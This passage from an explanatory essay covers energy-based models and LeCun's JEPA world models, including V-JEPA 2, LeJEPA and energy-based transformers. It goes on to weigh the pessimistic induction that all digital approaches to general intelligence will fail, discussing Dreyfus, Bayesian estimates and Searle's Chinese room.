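| Keep the same speed | 2 | 0.135 | 25.9% |
| Speed up | 4 | 0.018 | 3.5% |

The model chooses to slow down, because 1 is the lowest energy. The probabilities come from the formula

P(y | x) = exp(−F(x, y)) / Σ exp(−F(x, y′))

where the sum runs over every candidate y′ and comes to 0.52 here. Dividing by the sum doesn't change the order of the candidates, so a driver who only needs a decision can skip it. This saves almost nothing with three candidates, but if the candidates were images the sum would have far too many terms to calculate.

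Dawid and LeCun therefore propose doing without probabilities in such cases. But energies come in arbitrary units, so engineers can't easily combine separately trained models, and it is harder to tell how certain a model is.

Energies also avoid the blur that results when a network has to make a single prediction. For the ball that is equally likely to roll one metre left or right, the energy function

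F(y) = (y² − 1)²

is 0 at y = 1 and y = −1, and 1 in the middle, so it accepts both real outcomes and rejects the compromise. A program can find one of them by starting anywhere else and moving downhill. From y = 0.5, with steps of 0.1 times the slope, it goes to 0.65, 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. This is gradient descent again, but it changes the answer instead of the network's weights.

### How training can collapse

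Training has to give low energy to the pairs of x and y that occur in the data. If it does nothing else, a flexible network can give every pair the same low energy, which researchers call collapse. A collapsed model would give speeding up on snow the same energy as slowing down.

Contrastive methods prevent collapse by raising the energy of wrong answers. For a right answer y and a wrong answer y′, one such method uses the error

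max(0, F(x, y) − F(x, y′) + m)

which falls to zero once the wrong answer's energy is at least m above the right one's. With m = 2, "speed up" in the table is already high enough, but "keep the same speed" still produces an error of 1. The weakness of these methods is that a video frame can be wrong in a vast number of ways, and the number of wrong answers a method needs may grow exponentially with the size of the data.

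Regularised methods instead limit how much of the space of answers can have low energy. Lowering the energy of the real data then raises it elsewhere, so training doesn't need examples of wrong answers. Dawid and LeCun consider these methods more promising.

They also point out that the usual training of language models is a contrastive method. Its error is −log P, which equals

F(x, y) + log Σ exp(−F(x, y′))

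Reducing the training loss lowers the energy of the right word and raises the energies of the others. So by LeCun's account, a model that produces probabilities is a special case of an energy-based model.

### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

LeCun's main design is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One encoder turns x, such as the start of a video, into a representation, which is a list of numbers. Another encoder does the same for y, the continuation. A predictor then tries to work out the representation of y from that of x, and the energy is its error:

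F(x, y) = distance between Pred(Enc(x)) and Enc(y)

The network doesn't have to produce pixels, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. But it may leave out too much. In the extreme case, called collapse, both encoders give the same list of numbers for every input, so the prediction is always perfect but the lists carry no information about the input.

To plan, the system also gives the predictor possible actions and searches for those whose predicted result has the lowest cost. LeCun's full proposal includes a short-term memory, a built-in cost for states like hunger and pain, and a trained module that predicts future costs. It also stacks several JEPAs so the system can plan at several time scales.

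Dawid and LeCun add a hidden variable z for events that could go more than one way. For the ball, z would be "left" or "right". The model can then make one prediction for each value of z.

### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

LeCun and his colleagues at Meta tried the design on real robots. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the network had to predict the representations of the hidden parts from the visible ones. To prevent collapse, they took the target representations from a slowly changing copy of the encoder that training could not adjust directly.

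The network had now watched a great deal but had never moved anything. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with a record of the arm's movements. The finished system chooses a movement as follows:

1. A person supplies a picture of the goal, and the encoder turns it into a representation.
2. The program samples several hundred possible movements, and the predictor estimates the representation that each would lead to.
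3. The program keeps the movements whose results come closest to the goal, samples new ones near them, and repeats this several times.
4. The arm makes the movement that results from this search, the camera takes a new picture, and the program plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, which learns to imitate recorded robot movements, and Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, after training both further on the same collection of robot recordings. They tested Cosmos in only one of the laboratories, so the last column gives V-JEPA 2's results in that laboratory.

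| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, one lab | V-JEPA 2, same lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

Each laboratory ran only ten trials per result, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 80% and 0% is too large to be chance. Octo carried a box almost as well as V-JEPA 2, succeeding in 70% of trials compared with 75%.

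Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, although it compared only 80 at a time. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and compared 800 at a time. This supports LeCun's view that generating every detail wastes computation when the aim is to plan. But Cosmos might have chosen better if it could have compared as many movements, so the result doesn't show that it understood the scene less well.

The tasks were also easier than they sound. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems planned only one movement ahead. To pick up an object and place it, V-JEPA 2 needed pictures of the object in the gripper, near its destination, and finally in place, so people had already divided the task into steps. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Neither baseline was as capable as π0.5, the system that cleaned kitchens in unfamiliar homes.

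Assran and colleagues write that longer plans are difficult because "autoregressive prediction suffers from error accumulation". Their predictor is a transformer that predicts each representation from the earlier ones, so LeCun's objection to language models also applies to his own design. The remedy is similar too, because the system gets a new picture after every movement and can use it to correct its errors.

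The V-JEPA 2 training objective also has no hidden variable z. If an event could go two ways and the difference matters, the predictor has to output a compromise between the two representations, or the encoder has to leave the difference out.

V-JEPA 2 trained on only 62 hours of robot data, but it also trained on a million hours of video, which would take more than a century to watch continuously. By the standard that Lake and colleagues set, it still needs far more experience than a child, though most of that experience is unlabeled video, which is easy to collect.

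### A simpler defence against collapse

V-JEPA 2's slowly changing copy is one of several tricks that researchers found by trial and error. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compared the search for such tricks to "a game of Whac-A-Mole" and looked for a principle to replace them. They proved, under certain assumptions, that when nobody yet knows what tasks a network's representations will serve, it is best to spread them as an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points that is densest in the middle and spreads equally in every direction.

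Their method adds a penalty to the training error:

error = prediction error + λ × departure from the Gaussian

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. To measure the departure, a program looks at the cloud along many random directions and checks whether the points form a bell curve along each. A collapsed network puts all its points in one place, so the penalty is large.

A network trained in this way on about a million images reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, with only a simple classifier added. DINOv2, a leading image model trained on 142 million images, reached 86.1% in tests by Assran and colleagues, but with a more powerful classifier. LeJEPA networks trained on pictures of galaxies did better on such pictures than DINOv2 and its successor, which had trained on everyday images.

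Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute the principle. They found that LeJEPA's representations do not form a round Gaussian cloud, because the prediction error pulls them away from it. Their own penalty, with a less strict target, reached the same accuracy on ImageNet with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. The method works, but the proof can't fully explain why, since it describes a state that the networks don't reach.

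Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used the same penalty to train a small planning model with 15 million weights. One graphics processor can train it in a few hours from recordings of pictures and actions. They compared it on four simulated tasks with two other JEPAs: PLDM, which also learns from pixels alone, and DINO-WM, which uses DINOv2 as a ready-made encoder. LeWorldModel did best at pushing a block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm to a target. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm. Both other models did better than LeWorldModel at the easiest task, moving between two rooms, perhaps because such a simple world has too little variety to fill a Gaussian cloud. LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

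Maes and colleagues also tested for surprise, as psychologists do with infants. When an object jumped to another place, the model's prediction error rose sharply in all three settings. When an object suddenly changed colour, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers take this as a sign that the model is more sensitive to physics than to appearance. But objects don't normally change colour either, and IntPhys 2, the test with impossible videos, includes the principle that objects keep their properties.

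LeWorldModel can plan only a short way ahead, and Maes and colleagues suggest a hierarchy of models as a future solution. LeCun had proposed such a hierarchy in 2022.

### Transformers that search for each word

Energy-based methods can also produce text. An ordinary transformer can only do more computation on a problem by writing more tokens. In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) built a transformer that takes a text and a guess at the next token, and calculates an energy for the pair. The guess starts random, and the program improves it in steps that lower the energy, as in the example of the ball. The program can take more steps for a hard token than for an easy one, and the energy at each step estimates how good the guess is.

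Gladstone and colleagues argue that checking an answer is easier than producing one, so a network that learns to check may cope better with unfamiliar cases. Checking a path through a maze, for example, is much easier than finding one. They report that energy-based models improved up to 35% faster than a standard transformer as data, size or computation grew, and that extra computation while answering improved their language results by 29% more than it improved the transformer's. The gains were larger on data less like the training data, which is where Marcus expects networks to fail.

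These figures compare rates of improvement, and the energy-based models started a long way behind. According to *Transformers Energized*, a summary of the work on the education site DeepLearning.AI, they needed about ten times as much computation as ordinary transformers to predict text equally well, and improved 3% faster for each addition of computation. If both models follow power laws and the 3% is the difference between their exponents, the energy-based model catches up when computation has grown by a factor of

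10^(1/0.03) ≈ 10³³

which no one could ever afford. The slopes could change at larger sizes, and a developer who runs out of text before running out of computers might still prefer a model that learns more from each page. But on this evidence, energy-based transformers are not a cheaper way to build a language model. The baseline was also a standard transformer, and not one that developers had trained to reason in a chain of thought.

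### Are language models energy-based models already?

Ou (2024), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, calls energy-based models "radically different" from autoregressive ones. An energy-based model can score a whole answer at once, while an autoregressive model assigns probabilities one token at a time. Only the energy-based model therefore seems able to look ahead.

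In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) proved that autoregressive and energy-based models can represent exactly the same probabilities for texts of limited length. A journey with two turns illustrates how. Each turn has a penalty, and the energy of a route is the sum of its penalties. Turning left at the start has a penalty of 0 and turning right has a penalty of 1, but after a left turn, both options have a penalty of 3. After a right turn, going left has a penalty of 0 and going right has a penalty of 3.

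| Route | Energy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 3 | 10.2% |
| Left, then right | 3 | 10.2% |
| Right, then left | 1 | 75.7% |
| Right, then right | 4 | 3.8% |

A program that scored only the first turn would go left. But a next-step model that reproduces this table must give "right" a probability of 75.7% + 3.8% = 79.5% for the first turn. Although the model chooses one turn at a time, its probability for the first turn takes the second into account.

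In general, the next-token model needs the score

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s, y)

where s is the text so far, r is the score of the token y by itself (here, minus its cost), and V summarises the value of every possible continuation:

V(s, y) = log Σ exp(q(s + y, y′))

The sum is over every possible next token y′. In the example, V is about 0.05 after a right turn and −2.31 after a left turn, so q is −0.95 for "right" and −2.31 for "left".

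Computing V directly is infeasible for real text, because with 50,000 possible tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token answers. But Blondel and colleagues also proved that this calculation is unnecessary. If training reaches the lowest possible error, a next-token predictor learns the same probabilities as an energy-based model trained on the same examples, and the predictor's scores already include V.

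The connection is even closer when developers train a language model on people's ratings. They usually reward highly rated answers while penalising the model for moving too far from the original. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward) and divides by a sum over all answers, so it is an energy-based model. Developers train the language model to approximate this solution because drawing answers directly from it would take too long.

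Dawid and LeCun argued that normalising scores at each step, as a language model does, can distort its choices, because the scores at each step leave out how good the later steps are. Blondel and colleagues' proof shows that this distortion isn't inevitable, since the right scores for each step include the value of the later ones. "The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction" had argued that training a model to predict the next token is a poor way to teach it to plan. Blondel and colleagues reply that the difficulty is in reaching the best solution, not in the objective itself.

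The difficulty may still be serious. Their proof treats each model as an unlimited table of scores, whereas a real network has to estimate the value of all possible futures from the text so far. They tested the theory only on tiny artificial languages, where both kinds of model reached the same minimum. It could be much easier for a network to learn which complete answers are good than which first words lead to them. So the two kinds of model may differ greatly in practice, even though they can represent the same distributions over texts.

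Researchers also combine autoregressive and energy-based models. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) trained autoregressive models as energy-based ones to reduce the errors that build up during generation. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, trained language models to write texts whose overall features match those of good examples. In their experiments, this was as accurate as training with automatic answer checks, but needed no checker.

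The equivalence applies to sequences of discrete tokens, so it doesn't cover all of LeCun's proposal. His strongest argument for JEPA is that a model of the physical world should predict a summary of its sensory input. Whether the model then uses energies or probabilities is a separate choice.

### Models that generate what they predict

Other companies think a world model should generate images. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model that generates up to a minute of high-resolution video from one or more images, reconstructs scenes in 3D, and produces simulations for training robots. The model is partly autoregressive, and World Labs says it keeps improving with more computation. These are the company's own claims, mostly about how well the model generates and reconstructs scenes, whereas the V-JEPA 2 results are about how well a robot acts.

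The 2026 survey *World Models* describes JEPA as a shift to learning which aspects of the future are "predictable and relevant". But a detail can be hard to predict and still matter. When Maes and colleagues trained a separate network to turn LeWorldModel's predictions back into pictures, the pictures got the general scene right but partly lost details such as the angle of the robot's gripper. A robot can ignore the leaves on a tree, but it may drop a cup if it gets that angle wrong. A model that generates the whole picture has to show the gripper at some angle, though it may be the wrong one.

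The comparison with Cosmos favours JEPA for quick planning with a robot arm, but Cosmos is a video generator that Nvidia did not build for this purpose. There is no similar comparison with Atlas.

### AMI Labs

LeCun, who calls language models a dead end, left Meta in November 2025 to develop world models at a new company, AMI Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, when it had no product or research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. In Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, the company's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says the project "starts with fundamental research" and can't release a product in three months.

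Shortly before the launch, LeCun and several future members of the company published VL-JEPA, which connects images and language. LeMagIT reports that VL-JEPA matched somewhat larger models at visual tasks with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. LeWorldModel appeared in the same month as the funding round but gives LeCun's affiliation as New York University.

As of September 2026, the company was still in a "research and building phase", its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said at a conference. His remark is reported in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The investment shows that investors expect the approach to work, but the evidence that it does still comes from Meta and the universities.

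### Energy without special hardware

The word "energy" comes from physics, where a ball rolling downhill or a hot object cooling settles into a state of lower energy. Some early energy-based models, such as Hopfield networks, used mathematics from the physics of magnets. Engineers have built analog circuits whose voltages settle into a low-energy state, so the circuit itself does the search. For some problems, such hardware might find an answer faster or with less electricity.

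However, the energy in a model like V-JEPA 2 is a number that a program calculates, unrelated to the electricity the computer uses. The steps that took the ball from 0.5 to 0.97 are ordinary arithmetic. A digital computer rounds each result, but it can use more digits if the rounding matters. V-JEPA 2 planned the arm's movements on a single gaming graphics card, and the arm moved smoothly even though every number in the plan was a string of bits.

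LeCun's alternative is therefore as digital as the systems he criticises. If it gives machines the common sense he finds missing, then earlier networks were limited by what they had to predict and how they chose their answers. It may also fail, perhaps because no one can make the hierarchy of models work, and that would count against one more digital method. An analog computer that searched the same badly learned energies would reach the same bad answers.

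## Do past failures show that every digital approach will fail?

If energy-based models disappoint too, a pessimist can add them to a list of digital methods that goes back to the 1950s. The pessimistic induction uses this list as evidence about methods that nobody has tried yet. A bare count of failures proves little, because most new ideas fail in any field. The argument is stronger if the failures resemble each other:

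1. Researchers have programmed digital computers in very different ways, including logical rules, huge collections of hand-written facts, and neural networks that learn.
2. Each way produced impressive early results, and capable people expected it to lead to general intelligence.
3. Each then got stuck in much the same place, on the common sense that lets people cope with unfamiliar situations.
4. Such different methods are unlikely to get stuck in the same place by coincidence, so they probably share the cause.
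5. All of them were digital, so the next digital method will probably get stuck there too.

The failed methods shared features besides being digital, so the argument depends on whether digital computation explains the failures better than those other features do.

### Laudan's argument about scientific theories

This kind of argument comes from a dispute in the philosophy of science. Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least roughly true, since their success would otherwise be a miracle. Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) replied with examples of theories that had worked well and were false. In the 1830s and 1840s, for instance, physicists explained the attraction between oppositely charged bodies by an electrical fluid that does not exist. Anti-realists conclude that scientists will sooner or later abandon today's successful theories too (Stanford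 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Realism and Theory Change in Science*).

The AI version also reasons from past cases to future ones. Laudan cited successful theories that turned out to be false, whereas the AI pessimist cites methods that failed and infers that the idea behind them, that a digital program can be intelligent, is false.

Some of Laudan's other examples count against that inference. Atomic theories were inadequate for 2,000 years before one succeeded, and in the eighteenth century the atomic theory did so badly that most chemists gave it up. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move was unsuccessful for about thirty years before geologists accepted a modified version. Atoms exist and continents do move, so theories based on a correct general idea can fail for a very long time.

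### Two objections and what they mean for AI

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, objected that Laudan's reasoning ignores base rates. He compared a theory's success to a positive result on a medical test. Suppose scientists have proposed 1,000 theories, 20 of them true, and that 95% of the true theories succeed but only 5% of the false ones do. Then 19 true theories and 49 false ones succeed. Most of the successful theories a historian finds would be false, even though success raises the chance that a theory is true from 2% to 28%. To judge how reliable a sign of truth success is, the historian also needs to know how many false theories failed.

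Marc Lange objected in 2002 that a few subjects where theories change often can supply most of the list. Suppose scientists have studied ten questions. They answered nine correctly on the first try, but have held 21 theories on the tenth, all false. Then 21 of the 30 theories are false, but at any given time nine of the ten accepted theories are true.

Lewis's objection applies directly to AI. A method's failure is evidence of a limit that all digital methods share only to the extent that the method would have been less likely to fail without such a limit. Lange's objection applies only in part, because his conclusion is about how many current theories are true, whereas no current AI method has uncontroversially reached general intelligence. But it is a useful warning about counting failures. Researchers constantly replace network designs, so a pessimist who counts every discarded design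 can get a long list of failures from one line of work.

Psillos's *Resisting the pessimistic induction* defends realism by narrowing the set of past theories from which Laudan generalises. A similar reply is available for AI, since a failure that researchers have traced to a particular training method or architecture is little evidence that programs without it will fail.

### The inference in numbers

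Let L be the hypothesis that all digital approaches share a limit that keeps them from general intelligence. Suppose L has a probability of 10% before we look at the record. If L is true, every digital approach fails. If it is false, suppose each still fails with a probability of 80%, because the problem is hard. By Bayes' rule, after n independent failures

P(L | n failures) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ)

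| Independent failures | Probability of a shared limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 91% |

If three systems failed for the same reason, such as learning only from text, their failures count as one, and the probability rises only to 12%.

These inputs are made up, and the result depends heavily on them. If approaches failed half the time without a shared limit, it would take four failures to make the limit more likely than not, compared with 43 if they failed 95% of the time.

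Each new AI method will probably fail, but this is no reason to think that all of them will. By the same calculation, after three independent failures the next approach has an 84% chance of failing, hardly more than the 82% before any of them. But the chance that at least one of the next ten will succeed is 73%.

### Dreyfus and symbolic AI

The list of failures starts with symbolic AI, which tried to produce intelligence from explicit facts and rules. In 1957, Allen Newell, John Shaw and Herbert Simon described the Logic Theorist, a program that soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. By the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1982 he called it one of the hardest problems in science.

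The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had doubted the optimists since 1965, when he described AI's pattern as "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" (quoted in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, Chauvet's short 2018 history of such criticism).

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) explained why he expected the difficulties to last. They had begun when programs failed to understand children's stories because they lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Researchers responded by writing down more facts. Dreyfus thought common sense consists mostly of skills, which people don't store as facts. A chess grandmaster, for example, sees the right move immediately instead of following rules as a beginner does. Dreyfus also argued that people find it easier to think of what matters when they know more about a situation, whereas a program with more facts takes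 longer to search through them.

One of Dreyfus's examples comes from Doug Lenat, the founder of the Cyc project: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers know that "it" is the dog, but if Mary smashed it or pressed her nose against it, they know that "it" is the window. Dreyfus thought that we understand this by imagining what we would feel and do in Mary's place, rather than by consulting facts about dogs and windows.

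Dreyfus called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme, a term from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Such a programme does well in a small area, expands, runs into problems its methods can't solve, and loses its researchers once a better alternative appears. But Dreyfus said that neither this failure nor anything else had proved symbolic AI impossible. He also held that a computer simulating a neural network is not the kind of symbol system he objected to. So he was mainly criticizing one way of programming digital computers.

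His next argument is the best support for a broader pessimism. He thought the problem of common sense was coming back in neural networks, even though they work quite differently from earlier systems. A network has to generalise as people do, and he saw no principled way to make it do so. He told the story of an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks among trees, but had only learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The story is probably a legend, though real networks have learned shortcuts like this. He concluded that the neural network approach was probably "merely getting its deserved chance to fail".

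Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic AI. Cyc kept growing without becoming generally intelligent. But language models now routinely work out what "it" means in sentences like the one about Mary, even though they have no experience of standing at a shop window. They learned to do this from examples rather than a list of facts, which fits his criticism of symbolic AI, and they did it on digital computers.

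### The first-step fallacy

In a 2012 article, Dreyfus also attacked the optimists' reasoning. He borrowed the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel for the mistake of assuming that an early success is the first step on a path to the goal, when more progress of the same kind may never reach it.

This is a good objection to treating rising test scores as proof that general intelligence is on the way. But it shows only that a particular approach may fail, not that general intelligence is out of reach. It also counts against pessimists, because if early success is a poor guide to where a method will end up, early trouble is too.

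### Cycles of promise and disappointment

Chauvet says the pattern Dreyfus described repeats every thirty years. In his account, critics challenged the first programs and Rosenblatt's early neural network around 1958, symbolic AI and a new generation of networks in 1988, and deep learning from 2018. The dates fit less neatly than Chauvet suggests, because Dreyfus says his work on the subject began in 1965. With only three rounds of criticism, the thirty-year interval could also be a coincidence.

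Funding also went through cycles. AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says the field went through several "winters" because it had promised too much. But a winter shows only that a method fell short of what was promised, not that it had reached its limit. Many of the methods kept improving after the excitement had passed. For example, programs that reason with logical rules never led to general intelligence, but they now check the designs of computer chips.

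### How many independent failures are there?

All four critiques were mainly about neural networks trained by gradient descent. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) draws a family tree of AI systems that puts modern game-playing programs, image generators and language models on the same branch. Sublime also thinks deep networks are a poor basis for general intelligence, but the tree shows why the weaknesses of these systems shouldn't count as many separate failures.

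The four critiques don't describe a single failure either. Learning from text alone doesn't explain why a network trained on pixels needed hundreds of hours to learn Frostbite. If the critiques amount to two independent failures, the probability of a shared limit in the example above is about 15%.

A pessimist can make the sample more varied by adding older methods, such as symbolic AI. Dreyfus describes two more. One uses programs that respond directly to their surroundings without an internal model, and the other is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Probabilistic programs, such as the one that learned letters from a single example, are another family. That gives perhaps five families, though the boundaries between them are unclear. Some have also been combined. AlphaGo, for example, used neural networks, reinforcement learning and search.

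Five independent failures would raise the probability to 25%. But the five approaches had more in common than being digital. Until recently, they all ran on computers that were very slow by current standards, and their designers knew little about how people acquire common sense. Either could explain why different methods stopped making progress at the same point.

Analog hardware has failed too. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, built in the late 1950s, stored its weights as the positions of motor-driven dials. In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights can't compute the "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The proof applied whether the weights were dial positions or digital numbers, and the remedy was to add layers.

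### Does "not yet" count as failure?

The history of perceptrons also shows how hard it is to tell when an approach has failed. In 1975, a pessimist would have listed neural networks among the failures. They regained favour in the 1980s, lost it again, and became the dominant method after 2012.

We can't yet count language models as a failure or a success, because their abilities are still growing. The same is true of energy-based models and neurosymbolic systems, which researchers have tested mostly on narrow tasks. The evidence on all three resembles what statisticians call censored data. For example, when a clinical trial ends while some patients are still alive, doctors know only how long those patients have survived so far.

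In addition, an unbroken record of failure is normal before a first success. Every attempt at controlled, powered flight in an aeroplane had failed before 1903. Such a record is stronger evidence that future attempts will fail if it includes many serious, independent attempts.

### The opposite induction

The same history has led other people to the opposite conclusion. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argued that over seventy years, general methods that make use of ever more computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. He gave four main examples:

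- In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the disappointment of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.
- In Go, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded about twenty years later, after much effort to avoid search by using human knowledge.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and of the human vocal tract, and deep learning then improved on those.
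- In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

An optimist can infer from this that more computing power will overcome today's obstacles too. Sutton's examples count against pessimism about digital machines, since digital computers achieved all four successes. But the successes share a cause, because each relied on computing getting cheaper, so they aren't independent by the standard applied to the pessimist. They were also all on fairly narrow tasks. Sutton's lesson doesn't favour language models in particular. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he doubted that they were the right place to start, because they learn by imitating people rather than from their own experience.

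### Predicted limits and broken promises

Forecasters have gone wrong in both directions, as a selection shows:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Minsky, late 1960s: AI largely solved within a generation | It was not |
| Dreyfus, 1960s: good translation, pattern recognition, chess and Go may have to wait for a new type of computer | Digital computers do all four |
| Lenat, around 1990: Cyc has a 60% chance of success | Cyc did not produce general intelligence |
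| Dreyfus, 1992: symbolic AI's dream of general intelligence will probably be over by 2000 | Largely right |
| Dreyfus, 1992: no known way for reinforcement learning to cope with far more situations than it met in training | Networks did so in Go by 2016 |
| Bender and Koller, 2020: a pure language model can't add three and five | GPT-3 could add within weeks |
| LeCun, 2022: giving a language model a new goal is "essentially impossible" | People do it routinely |

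The forecast about a new type of computer comes closest to a claim about digital machines in general. According to Chauvet, Dreyfus was following a remark by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who thought that efficient machines for translation and pattern recognition might need a computer whose individual parts don't have simple, easily described functions. Shannon was partly right, because the units of a trained neural network often don't have such functions. But the network can run as a program on an ordinary digital computer, where every circuit has a simple function.

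Sublime recounts that people also long thought traditional programs could never master Go. They were right about programs that rely on exhaustive search, but AlphaGo did not search exhaustively.

In both cases, the critics had found a real weakness in one method, and then a different digital method succeeded. This pattern weakens the pessimistic induction, but the table doesn't measure how often critics are right, because people remember dramatic forecasts better than cautious ones. Several predicted limits also still stand. For example, no robot can clear a table and fill the dishwasher on its first try in whatever home it is placed.

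### The AAAI survey of 2025

People sometimes cite the survey behind the AAAI report as evidence that experts share the pessimists' doubts. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and about a fifth were students.

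This question was about scaling up current methods, not about whether digital computers could be generally intelligent. Someone who thinks all digital machines share a limit would have answered "unlikely", but so would someone who thinks researchers need a better program. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun, who had said that scaling up language models would not be enough, but LeCun does not reject digital machines.

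Other answers suggest that many respondents wanted a different digital method. In AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8%, or about 160 people, said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Only a little over half of the respondents answered these questions. In its chapter on robots, the panel also sees "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building machines with bodies that perform as well as people or better.

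The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Many respondents might answer differently now that the models of 2026 exist, and they might disagree about whether those models are scaled-up versions of earlier ones or something new.

### What a pessimist can reply

A pessimist can answer that machines passed the predicted limits only because the tests, such as chess, Go and even exam questions, required less general intelligence than people had assumed. Sublime gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat strong players at the video game StarCraft II. At first it could play only one of the game's three sides, and it couldn't cope with maps it had not trained on, though even weak human players can handle a new map.

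The reply fits the calculation. If a shared limit would make digital machines half as likely to pass a certain test, a pass halves the odds that the limit exists. Each independent failure multiplies those odds by 1.25, so one pass cancels about three failures. But if machines would be just as likely to pass with the limit as without it, a pass is not evidence about whether the limit exists.

However, a pessimist who calls every test too easy after a machine passes it can never be proved wrong. To make a testable claim, they have to choose a task in advance and explain why a limit shared by all digital machines would make it hard. They could choose filling the dishwasher in an unfamiliar home, or learning a wide range of skills from no more experience than a child has. If digital machines did both, a pessimist who had chosen these tests would have to become much less confident.

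They could also make a weaker claim, that digital machines share no limit but general intelligence is so hard to program that each approach has a 98% chance of failing. Ten more attempts would then have only an 18% chance of producing at least one success. This is a serious possibility, and a long run of failures would support it. But it gives no reason to expect analog machines to do better, since their designers would also have to find out how general intelligence works.

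A pessimist can argue that 10% is too low a starting probability for a shared limit. If they start at 50%, three independent failures raise it to 66%, and three failures with one common cause raise it to 56%. Most of their confidence then comes from the starting figure, so they need a reason for the 50% that doesn't depend on the record of failures.

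## Is there an independent argument that no digital machine can understand?

Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed several arguments that all digital machines share a limit, some much older than deep learning. If the arguments about competence are right, digital machines will fail at certain tasks. Other arguments are meant to show that the machines don't grasp what words mean or aren't conscious, which could be true even of a machine that never failed at a task.

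### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which looks to him like "meaningless squiggles". He follows rules, written in English, for matching symbols by their shapes and passing other symbols back out. People outside treat the symbols they send in as questions and the ones he passes out as answers. They will think he speaks Chinese if the rules are good enough. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand Chinese.

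Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program only specifies what to do with symbols, not what they mean. He writes that the same argument would apply to "any Turing-machine simulation of human mental phenomena", not just to the programs of his day.

The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he thought this settled the matter, since the system would then contain nothing that isn't in him. But a Mac can run a Windows program inside an emulator, and that program can do things no Mac program on the machine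 can. A man who ran the Chinese program in his head might similarly host a second mind whose understanding he doesn't share, and Searle has to rule out this possibility, strange as it is, for his reply to work.

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, thinks the main weakness is that Searle relies on our intuition about a man with a book. To match a current language model, the man would need tens of thousands of lifetimes of work without a mistake. The book could instead list an answer to every possible five minutes of Chinese. At one character a second, chosen from 3,000, it would need

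3,000³⁰⁰ > 10¹⁰⁰⁰

pages, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Our intuitions come from ordinary books and may be worthless here. Schwitzgebel doesn't claim that the room would understand, only that Searle hasn't shown that it wouldn't.

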